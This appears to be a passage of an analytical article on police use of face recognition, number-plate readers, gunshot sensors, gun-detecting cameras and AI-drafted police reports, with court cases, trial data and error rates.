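In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes federal judge S. Chad Meredith's ruling of November 6, 2026.

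Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime. Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, which is required to overcome qualified immunity. This doctrine protects American officials from paying damages unless existing law made it clear that their conduct was illegal. Meredith decided that it did not protect Kilmer at this stage. He also saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

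Kilmer denies doing anything wrong, and the ruling does not establish that he did. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a suit this early, the judge generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once the evidence has been gathered. Other courts can follow the decision but do not have to.

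The ruling also leaves open the harder question of how much corroboration is enough. Osorio's complaint describes an arrest based only on the match. In the Williams, Dillon and Richardson cases, the police could also cite a line-up. If courts accept any line-up identification as corroboration, a detective could satisfy the ruling without learning anything new about the suspect. Detroit's settlement closes this gap there, and some states are writing their own limits into law.

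### Whether the fault lies in the investigation

Police who defend face searches argue that the technology solves serious crimes and that careless detectives cause the wrongful arrests. In the same 2023 BBC report, Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief in Miami, said that his force used Clearview about 450 times a year and that the software had helped solve several murders. He said his officers did not arrest people on the basis of a match alone, but either put the name in a photo line-up or solved the case by traditional means.

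The benefit is plausible. A detective with a clear picture of a killer and no name has few other ways to begin, and a lead that turns up the murder weapon is valuable however the police got it. But a list of solved cases is weak evidence of how large the benefit is, because some would have been solved anyway. One of Aguilar's two safeguards, the line-up, is also least reliable after a face search.

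The argument about careless detectives fits the known cases well. Time cards would have cleared Richardson, and bank records would have cleared Lipps. Police also arrested innocent people because of mistaken eyewitnesses long before they had face-recognition software, so banning it would not end wrongful arrests.

But the search brought these people into the investigation. No Fargo detective would have suspected a grandmother in Tennessee without it. A search of millions of faces can put anyone in the database under suspicion, including people with no connection to the place, the victim or the crime. The software therefore creates a new need for careful checking, and police forces have mostly responded with written warnings. The report on Williams contained such a warning, and Osorio's complaint says that Florence's policy allowed matches only as leads. An officer still went ahead without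 real evidence in Williams's case and, according to the complaint, in Osorio's.

Wessler suggests that police should treat a match like an anonymous tip, which they would do "all kinds of things" to confirm. Many police policies come close to this when they call a match a lead. The comparison may even overstate the value of a match, since an anonymous caller might have seen the crime, while a face search can only find people who look like the person in the picture.

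## Alerts that send officers to a person at once

Live facial recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist, and officers have to judge a match in seconds, before the person disappears into the crowd. A detective who searches old photographs, by contrast, has days to check a match before making an arrest. The advantage of a live match is that the person is still there, so an officer can ask who he is. Number-plate readers, gunshot sensors and cameras that detect guns also produce alerts that call for an immediate response.

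### From the watchlist to the street

Suppose the man who stole the plumber's tools has also missed a court date for an earlier burglary. Police can put his booking photograph on a watchlist and wait for him to walk past a camera. According to *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing's national guidance for England and Wales, the software then compares his face with every face on the list and sends an alert if any similarity score is above the match threshold. Otherwise, it should immediately delete the data it took from his face.

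Two people then judge the alert. The operator watches the system's screen, often in a police van, and compares the camera's picture with the one on the watchlist. An engagement officer in the street decides, with the operator's help, whether to approach the man. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), they should allow for anything that could affect the comparison, such as dim light or a head covering. An engagement officer who approaches him still has to establish who he is and whether there are grounds for arrest.

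The College defines a "false alert" as one that the operator rejects from the pictures alone, and a "confirmed false alert" as one that turns out to be wrong after an officer has engaged with the person. If a force records many confirmed false alerts but no false alerts, its operators are not preventing any mistaken stops.

The British Transport Police, which covers the railways, promises in its policy (2026) that a person will always decide whether to approach someone after an alert. In early British trials, officers varied considerably in how they made that decision.

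### The London trials

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019, and independent researchers watched the last six from start to finish. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) traces what happened after 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 alerts and accepted 26. They lost four of the people they were looking for in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that eight of those stopped had been matched correctly and 14 had not.

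Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected alerts, so some of those alerts may have been correct. Even if all 16 were wrong, officers rejected only 16 of at least 30 wrong alerts, so the on-screen review caught at most about half of the software's mistakes.

*‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, a later article by Fussey, Davies and Innes on the same tests, gives slightly different figures, but the difference is too small to matter here. Its table adds up to 43 alerts, of which officers accepted 27 and verified nine, although its text gives 26 accepted out of 42.

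The researchers saw several reasons why officers accepted so many alerts. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Whenever London's officers disagreed about an alert, they stopped the person. At a briefing before one test, an officer said the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Operators often read similarity scores aloud, and in several cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. Some also considered what offence the person on the watchlist was wanted for, which has no bearing on whether two faces match.

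Equipment failures and officers' positioning also left less time to think. During a test in Soho, the radio in the van failed, so the officer who had seen the alert ran after the man himself. By then the man had crossed most of Leicester Square. A calmer look at the pictures showed that he lacked the moles of the man on the watchlist and had different coloured eyes from him. At Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a woman flagged for serious firearms offences had walked past the team into a busy shopping centre before they could react. When officers eventually found her, she was the wrong person.

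In the two Stratford tests, officers accepted all five alerts and verified none of them as correct. They first rejected a match on the third day of observation, and after that they rejected matches slightly more often.

### The Champions League final in Cardiff

South Wales Police tried similar software at 12 events between June 2017 and March 2018, and the researchers recorded how many alerts operators found credible. At the first event, the Champions League football final in Cardiff, operators found 78 of 2,632 alerts credible.

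| Deployments | Alerts | Alerts that operators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| London, six tests in 2018–19 (Fussey and Murray) | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Cardiff, Champions League final (Fussey and colleagues) | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| South Wales, 11 later events (Fussey and colleagues) | 268 | 80 (30%) |

Disagreements in South Wales did not always end in a stop, which is some evidence that officers there were more sceptical than those in London. But the quality of the alerts was also very different. The watchlist for the final included pictures from British, Spanish and Italian police, some taken during surveillance, in which people were smiling, squinting or tilting their heads. Many alerts had low similarity scores. London's officers received about seven alerts a day, while South Wales received more than 650. That was far more than its street teams could have followed up, so operators had to reject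 most of them whatever they thought of the software.

Acceptance also varied within South Wales, from 3 percent of alerts at the final to all six at a Liam Gallagher concert. The force had improved its photographs by then, and during the trial it upgraded the algorithm and raised the threshold. Officers' readiness to follow the software seems to depend heavily on how many alerts they get and how plausible these look. The figures don't show which force judged better. The South Wales table records whom operators believed to be on the watchlist, but not how often they were right. The 5 percent override rate in Spain's VioGén system has the same limitation.

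The operators' mood in the van also mattered. In Cardiff, constant false alerts bored and frustrated them, and one operator who saw few correct alerts came to trust the system less, even though colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests that day. In London, operators were bored because almost nothing happened during their long shifts. Fussey and colleagues suggest that bored officers may lean towards accepting a rare alert because it gives them something to do. London's system still produces only a handful of alerts per deployment, but nearly all are now correct.

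### False alerts per face and per alert

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and arrested 962 people after alerts, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Ten alerts were false. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) puts the total number of alerts at 2,077.

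These figures give two very different error rates. Ten false alerts among three million faces is about 0.0003 percent, the rate the Met quotes. Ten among 2,077 alerts is about 0.5 percent, or one in 208. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, objects to the rate per face because it can look tiny even when most alerts are wrong. It cites a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 that produced one correct alert and seven false ones.

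The table compares these figures with the totals from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which lists every deployment from January 6 to October 16.

| | Oxford Circus, February 2020 | Year to September 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 8,600 | Over 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 8 | 2,077 | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 7 | 10 | 17 |
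| False alerts per face | 0.081% | 0.0003% | 0.0004% |
| False alerts per alert | 87.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Arrests | – | 962 | 1,496 |

A passer-by who is not on the watchlist can use the rate per face to judge the risk of a mistaken stop. An officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs the rate per alert. Neither rate can replace the other, because the rate per alert also depends on how many wanted people walk past.

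Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 300,000 passers-by and correctly flags nine in ten of the wanted people it scans. A camera that scans 30,000 people a day will produce a false alert about once every ten days. If ten wanted people pass each day, the software will also produce about 90 correct alerts in those ten days, so only about 1 percent of alerts will be false. If only one wanted person passes in ten days, about half of the alerts will be false. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but an officer should be much more doubtful of an alert in the second.

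By either measure, London's system has become far more accurate since 2020, although a single day at Oxford Circus is a small basis for comparison. It improved even though the watchlists grew, and a longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it. The London tests in 2018 and 2019 used lists of 306 to 2,401 people, while the lists in 2026 had roughly 15,000 to 19,000. The Met has also raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.64, which usually means fewer false alerts but more missed matches.

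These figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. To measure this, a force can put its own staff on a special watchlist, send them past the camera and count the alerts. The College of Policing calls such a list a blue watchlist.

The count of false alerts also leaves out mistakes in the watchlist itself, because an alert counts as correct if the software recognised the right person. In the London trials, the software correctly recognised some people who were listed as wanted for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Officers arrested them for lesser matters that probably would not have put them on the list.

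Even a correct match to an accurate watchlist may give officers no reason for an arrest. In 2026, only about half of the alerts led to one. Some watchlists include people who must obey court-imposed conditions, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 were stopped without having broken theirs, though supporters can reasonably call such checks useful supervision.

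Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Statistical significance here depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were black. If the share was 40 percent and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten being black would be about 1 percent. If the share was half, the chance would be about 5 percent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the imbalance unless black people made up about half of the crowd.

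This doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm is worse at recognising black faces. If black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, black passers-by have more faces to be confused with, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses. But an innocent person's risk of being wrongly matched also depends on the watchlist and the choice of location, which a laboratory test of the algorithm doesn't measure.

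### Whether rare errors make officers less watchful

The 17 false alerts in 2026 occurred over 295 deployments. An operator who worked at two deployments a week would see a false alert about every two months. Nearly every alert the operator saw would be correct, and automation bias tends to be stronger with tools that are consistently accurate.

The Met's records may contain a sign of this. In the year to September 2025, officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged, and they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. The 2026 records list all 17 false alerts as confirmed false alerts. If the Met uses the College's definitions, officers engaged with all 17 people, and operators did not reject any alerts based on the pictures.

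The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but it could have causes other than inattention. The Met may have recorded false alerts differently in 2025, and officers may have lost sight of the four people they didn't stop. The records also contain clerical errors. One row, for Bromley in September, lists seven alerts and four arrests but no true or false alerts.

The false alerts have probably also become harder to spot. As the software improves and the threshold rises, the obvious mistakes disappear, and those that remain involve people who look very much like someone on the list. Even an attentive operator would catch fewer of these than of the poor matches in Cardiff. Passport staff had the same problem with the eight most similar faces from a million photographs.

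A force could check how officers handle these alerts with test cases like those proposed for face searches, such as an occasional alert that pairs a member of staff with a lookalike. The force would need a way to cancel the alert before an officer stopped anyone.

Operators are also moving further from the street. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture, and staff watched the feeds remotely. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Officers briefly stopped the person wrongly flagged. A remote operator can't look at someone directly, as an operator in a van can, so the officers on the ground become more important as a check.

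The Met also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier. Without a comparable area that had no cameras, nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met planned to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) describes permanent cameras planned for Oxford Street in December.

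### Shaun Thompson

A false alert does little harm if the officer on the street checks the match and accepts good evidence that it is wrong. On February 23, 2024, near London Bridge, facial recognition software matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother. Police stopped him, questioned him, and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. According to the South East Londoner, they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

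Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met’s Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed* explains that the brother was on bail on suspicion of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. The system had therefore led police to treat the alleged victim as the suspect.

A second look at the pictures would not have helped, because brothers can look very alike. Documents in Thompson's name were better evidence, because they did not depend on his face. Several documents, some perhaps with photographs or an address, would make it less likely that he was a wanted man carrying his brother's papers. The officers could also have checked police records for differences between the brothers, such as height, date of birth or tattoos. Instead, they threatened to arrest Thompson, which left him to disprove a match that the police had not established.

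Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. They lost on April 21, 2026. The High Court rejected their argument and called the policy "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch, according to its summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also has rules for watchlists and requires senior officers to approve each deployment.

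The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* presents the ruling as confirming that the technology has strong safeguards and that trained officers review every alert. The judges found the policy's safeguards adequate, but the claimants did not ask them to decide whether live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or disproportionate, or whether the Met had breached its equality duty. The court also did not decide whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully, because the policy dates from September 2024, almost seven months after police stopped him.

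The case also concerned discretion before the cameras are switched on. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had found that South Wales Police left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the system. Fussey and colleagues observed that this overlooked a further discretion, the decision to accept an alert. The Met's revised policy dealt with the two problems the court had identified. The problem near London Bridge arose after the alert, when officers had to decide what would count as proof that the software was mistaken.

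### Number-plate readers

A plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate image to text, and checks the text against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. If the silver hatchback in the theft case were on the list, an alert would sound in the patrol car within seconds. A matching plate is in one way better evidence than a matching face, because no two vehicles in the same state should have the same number. However, the software can misread a character, the list may include a car its owner has already recovered, and two states can issue the same number.

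An officer can check for a misread by reading the plate. In March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread one digit on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus and reported that the car was stolen. It was dark, and the photograph was too blurred to read. An officer gave the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. That confirmation could not reveal the error, but the dispatcher's check also showed that the stolen vehicle was a GMC truck.

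Another officer then stopped Green without reading her whole plate. Officers pointed guns at her, handcuffed her, made her kneel, and held her for up to 20 minutes before discovering the mistake. A lower court dismissed her lawsuit, but in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court revived it, holding that a jury could find that the police had no reasonable suspicion for the stop and had used excessive force. Two sets of officers had handled the alert, and each could assume that the other had checked it. As in Skitka's experiment, involving a second person did not prevent the error.

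Officers can read a plate correctly and still stop the wrong vehicle. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was with four girls from her family, the youngest aged six. The plate number on her SUV matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Officers drew their guns, made the family lie face down in a car park and handcuffed some of them. Checking the number again would only have confirmed the match, so the officers needed to compare the state and the type of vehicle, both of which were plain to see.

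Police often treat stopping a car reported as stolen as high-risk, and draw their weapons before speaking to the driver. With a face recognition alert, an officer can often correct a mistake by asking for a name, but Green and Gilliam had no chance to explain until officers had used force. Reading the plate and looking at the car before the stop takes only a few seconds, and is therefore more valuable than any check afterward.

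### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot sensors are microphones on roofs and lampposts that pick up loud bangs. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a sensor that records a bang one second later than another is about 340 metres further from the source. Software can estimate where the sound came from by comparing the times recorded by three or more sensors. In the best-known system, made by ShotSpotter, the company's staff listen to the recording before sending an alert to the police.

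A gunshot-detection alert gives a time and a place but does not identify a suspect. Officers arrive expecting someone with a gun, but the people they find may be residents who came outside to see what the noise was. The alert alone gives officers no reason to suspect any particular person there.

Chicago's inspector general examined more than 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 that reviewers had classed as probable gunshots. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in about 9 percent of cases. Some of the other 91 percent may also have been gunshots, though critics sometimes call them all false. The shooter may have driven away, and officers may have missed the cartridge cases in the dark. But a reviewer's approval doesn't show that there was a shot. In most cases nobody knows what made the noise, so nobody can calculate a false-alert rate like the one for facial recognition.

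The inspector general also found that some officers cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason for stopping or searching people there. Unverified noises then become a reason to suspect everyone in a neighbourhood, and this is more likely where the city has installed sensors.

The sensors can still be useful, since many people who hear gunfire don't call the police, and an ambulance that arrives sooner may save a life. Eric Piza and colleagues later evaluated the technology in Kansas City and Chicago and found that it helped police collect more ballistic evidence but did not reduce the number of people shot. A force might reasonably want the sensors for the evidence, but it should not assume that faster alerts will prevent shootings.

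### Cameras that look for guns

Some schools and other public buildings use software that searches video for objects shaped like guns. Harmless objects far outnumber real weapons in that video. Suppose a school district has 1,000 cameras, each of which produces one false alert every two years, and someone brings a visible gun into a school once every five years. The district will get about 2,500 false alerts for each real gun. In this example, a system that makes very few mistakes per camera is still wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

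A human reviewer can remove most of these false alerts, because an umbrella or a phone is often recognisable at a second glance. But delay is dangerous if the gun is real, so a school may want to alert the reviewer, the head teacher and the police at the same time. Suppose the reviewer recognises an umbrella after 40 seconds and cancels the alert. If the head teacher has already phoned the police, cancelling it on the reviewer's screen does not stop the officers on their way, who still believe that a pupil has a gun.

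The alternative is to hold the alert until the reviewer has seen it, which would delay the response to a real gun by the same 40 seconds. A school that doesn't accept this delay needs a reliable way to send the cancellation to everyone who received the alert and anyone they have since called. Officers should also see the picture before they reach the pupil, so they can judge for themselves whether it shows a gun.

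## Police reports and intelligence drafted by language models

Language models can now write the first draft of an officer's report after a stop or an arrest. A small but growing number of Michigan departments use such tools, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026). Officers should be better at checking a draft report than a face match, because they were at the scene. But most of the draft will be right, which makes errors easy to miss, and reading it may change what the officer remembers.

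### From body-camera audio to a signed report

The best-studied tool is Draft One, which Axon launched in April 2024. After an incident, the officer enters basic details, such as the type and severity of the crime and whether it led to an arrest. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera, then sends the transcript and the details to a language model with a prompt containing Axon's standing instructions for writing a police report. The version tested in *No Man's Hand* used OpenAI's GPT-4. Fortune (2024) reports that a sergeant in Oklahoma City got a draft in eight seconds for a report that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes.

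The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) described the remaining steps in 2025 after studying user manuals and police records. The draft contains gaps in square brackets where the officer should add information, though the officer can delete them instead. The officer corrects the text, signs a statement that it came from Draft One and that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the department's records system. A supervisor then approves the report or sends it back, as with any other report.

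### What the microphone misses

Draft One uses only audio. Suppose the patrol officer in the theft case asks, "Mind if I look in the bag?" and the man unzips it without a word. The transcript contains the question but no answer. The draft might leave out how the bag was opened, or state that the man agreed. A court may need to know whether he opened it freely to decide whether to admit the drill as evidence.

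The transcript also lacks the initials on the drill, unless someone reads them aloud, and the officer's reasons for stopping the man. Those reasons matter most, because reasonable suspicion depends on what the officer knew before the stop. EFF quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who likewise said that transcripts miss what officers "saw" but "didn't say". Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, trained officers to say aloud what they do and see while recording. This would capture the initials, but an officer facing a man who may be armed has more urgent things to do.

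The software can also misinterpret speech. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that he is listening, which the draft could present as agreement or even a confession. A participant quoted in PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a British policy brief, listed regional accents, shouting, several speakers and background noise among the conditions that make transcription worse, and many arrests involve all four.

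In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog after a body camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Any reader would catch that mistake, but if a crime drama had been playing instead, the report could have attributed a line such as "he's got a gun" to a witness without looking odd.

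The microphone can also record what an officer missed. The Oklahoma City draft included a colleague's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. A correct detail like this may help the investigation, but the sergeant then signs a report that includes something he doesn't remember, and readers can't tell what he noticed from what was only in the recording.

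### The Manchester trial

Manchester's police department ran the first randomised trial of Draft One in 2024. The researchers assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write as usual, and measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. Officers with the tool were not significantly faster.

The table gives the estimated effect in minutes. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

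| Reports included | Average time without AI | Estimated effect of AI | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

Readers can learn almost nothing from the first row, because a few reports stayed open for a very long time, probably while officers did other work. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes and got one of more than 500. The estimates in the other rows are much more precise. If the tool had halved writing time, the second row would show a saving of more than 20 minutes, and the data rule out a saving that large.

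Leaving out long reports could hide savings on complicated cases. Another analysis kept every report but reduced the influence of extreme times. Its results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent cut in time to a 20 percent rise. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large saving, but it can't rule out a small one.

Several parts of the job explain the result. Draft One does not make the separate entries that officers must complete for every person they spoke to and every item they took. Many officers already use templates for common offences. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who helped run the trial, told Proof News that officers probably also spent time checking and correcting the drafts.

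Language models have improved much since the trial. A better model's drafts would presumably need fewer corrections, but officers would still have to make those entries and add what the camera's microphone didn't pick up. There is little newer evidence. In RTI International's podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the trial, said that more and more agencies using the tool had since found the same thing. The ACLU quotes his summary of a 2025 study in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing* mentions two randomized studies that did not find the savings early users reported, but both may refer to the Manchester trial. None of this evidence comes from a test of a tool built on a 2026 model.

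### Officers' impressions and vendors' claims

After the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed Manchester's officers and supervisors for *Writing at the speed of hype*. Among officers who had used Draft One, 48 percent said it saved them time. Adams goes too far in calling this belief simply false, because with an average effect near zero, some officers may still have saved time while others lost it. But officers who had not used Draft One held similar views of its speed and usefulness, so much of the enthusiasm seems to come from what officers expected of the tool. Barter thinks having less thinking to do also "feels like time savings".

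Claims from Axon and its customers are far more favourable. Axon advertised an 82 percent reduction in report-writing time, based on a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado. By October 2026 it claimed that the tool halved the time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). KQED gives Fort Collins averages of eight minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without. Part of that 65 percent cut could arise if officers used the tool mainly for simple incidents. Officers in Campbell, California, said they had saved about 50 hours in total in the first month.

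Axon also told Proof News that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by developers of a drafting system, gives almost the same figure, 21.93 minutes per report, based on users' claims. Proof News reports that the 82 percent figure came from officers' own estimates. The Campbell and developers' figures did too, and the Manchester survey is a reason to distrust such estimates.

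Anchorage's police department tried Draft One for three months but did not keep it because it did not save the time the department had hoped for, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). A department can check whether the tool works for its own officers by comparing the times in its records system, as the Manchester researchers did, instead of asking the officers.

### What supervisors notice

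A tool that saves no time could still be worth buying if it produced better reports. In its own blind study, Axon found that the tool improved terminology and coherence without making reports less complete, neutral or objective. Axon (2024) also reports finding no significant racial difference in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words, but this is reassuring only if its tests were large enough to detect a difference that mattered.

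In an independent study in 2026, Adams and his colleagues asked 92 supervisors to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The supervisors had spent an average of nearly 22 years approving reports and didn't know which ones involved AI. They produced 354 evaluations.

Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = .038), a drop that Adams estimates as from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. Overall quality ratings did not differ significantly. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports had used AI, and they approved about 22 percent of the reports in each group.

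The accuracy finding is less secure than it looks. Adams and colleagues tested six aspects of quality, and with six tests, one has a fair chance of reaching p = .038 by luck. They also point out that all six estimates were lower for the AI-assisted reports. If the estimates were independent and each equally likely to be higher or lower, all six would fall in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time. But they are probably not independent, since a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on everything. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to its reader, not how many errors it contained when checked against the video.

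The supervisors approved only 22 percent of reports, but they returned the AI-assisted ones no more often than the others. The ACLU reads the study as a sign that experienced managers recognise the AI's weakness on accuracy. The supervisors' ratings fit that reading, but in practice a rating has no effect unless the supervisor also sends the report back. A department that relies on supervisors to stop bad drafts would need to give them something to check the text against, such as the relevant minutes of video.

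### Errors that officers miss

Officers have a better chance than supervisors of catching a mistake, but they miss many. In a Carnegie Mellon University exercise, researchers asked experienced officers to correct reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes one of the errors they missed, a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and nothing at stake, so they might do better with real reports.

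The same researchers saw that a small change in wording can be a serious error. The notes for an assault case recorded that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but the AI's report stated that the victim had refused to go. An officer skimming the report might easily accept that sentence, and a defence lawyer could use it to suggest that the injuries were minor.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, stopped accepting AI-assisted narratives in 2024. According to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, their memo cited a Draft One report that placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. EFF (2024) quotes their warning that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review". An officer who swears that a report containing such an error is accurate has certified something false, and defence lawyers can raise it whenever that officer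 later testifies.

Axon tries to keep officers attentive by letting departments insert deliberate errors into drafts, and officers have to remove these errors. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that this helps much, because the inserted errors are unlike the ones a language model makes. An officer can learn to spot a sentence that obviously doesn't belong without checking plausible details, such as whether the victim refused treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found that a software bug had let officers get around Axon's safeguards at least three times.

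### Memory and testimony

An officer may have to testify about an arrest months or years later, and usually rereads the report first. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, told RTI International that one of the worst outcomes would be an officer admitting under cross-examination, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it". It is harder to notice when an officer sincerely remembers something that appeared only in the draft. Suppose the draft in the theft case wrongly says the alert about the hatchback came before the officer noticed the man. If the officer comes to remember it that way, the testimony will match the report, and a jury will seem to have two independent sources for the claim, although both came from the draft.

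Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened. Those who read the false information remembered the incident significantly less accurately, and the false information also affected their perceptions. The effects were strongest in people who identified closely with the police.

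The researchers tried two safeguards, actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage, and both were largely effective. In Skitka's flying task, telling students to verify every directive had made no difference. Readers of a report may find such an instruction easier to follow because they can stop at each sentence, whereas Skitka's students were steering at the same time.

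The participants had only read about the incident. An officer who struggled with a suspect in a hallway will remember some of it far better than someone who read a summary. But the officer's memory of details that seemed unimportant at the time, such as who spoke first, may be just as easy to distort as the participants' memories were. Officers also write many similar reports, so they have more incidents to mix up.

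Both safeguards take time. Watching 40 minutes of video takes as long as the Oklahoma City sergeant would have needed to write his report himself. A faster method is to let officers record their own account before they see the draft. Adams suggests that they start with an outline, rough notes or a spoken summary, have the model turn this into prose, and then edit every sentence. He argues that writing is a way of thinking, and that an officer who only reviews a text will remember less of the incident a year later. The earlier account would also give a court a record of what the officer remembered independently of the draft.

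### Drafts that nobody keeps

When EFF investigated Axon's Draft One, the program did not keep the model's original draft after the officer closed the window. The audit log recorded little more than the officer's request for a draft and signing of the statement. An Axon product manager said the company did not store drafts "by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Without the draft, nobody can establish whether a false sentence came from the model or the officer.

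Axon argues that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to keep every version either. But the officer writes all of those versions, whereas a company's software writes the first draft, which may contain claims the officer never made. The recording is a better safeguard because anyone with access can compare it with the final report, but it won't show how carefully the officer checked the draft.

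Suppose auditors compare 200 final reports with the video and find 15 errors that came from the software. If the drafts contained 60 such errors, officers caught three-quarters of them. If the drafts contained only those 15, officers caught none, and the reports are fairly accurate only because the model was. The department needs to know which is true, because if officers aren't catching errors, any additional ones the model makes will end up in the case files.

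Some departments can't list the reports that involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida adds a disclosure to each AI-assisted report, so it could find more than 3,000 from a four-month period with a keyword search.

California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, requires police to disclose the use of AI and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, according to EFF's description of the bill. *The Paperwork Revolution*, a post on the blog Fluent Nonsense, adds that the disclosure now has to appear on every page. Draft One, as EFF found it in 2025, could not meet the requirement to keep drafts. Utah also requires disclosure by law. A defence lawyer who sees the disclosure knows to ask about the software, but needs the draft to find out what the software contributed.

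### A football match that never took place

A police report can be checked against the body-camera recording, but police intelligence can come from a chatbot with no such original to check. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, advised the city's Safety Advisory Group to exclude visiting fans from a November 6 match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group recommends safety conditions for events. The force relied heavily on its account of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

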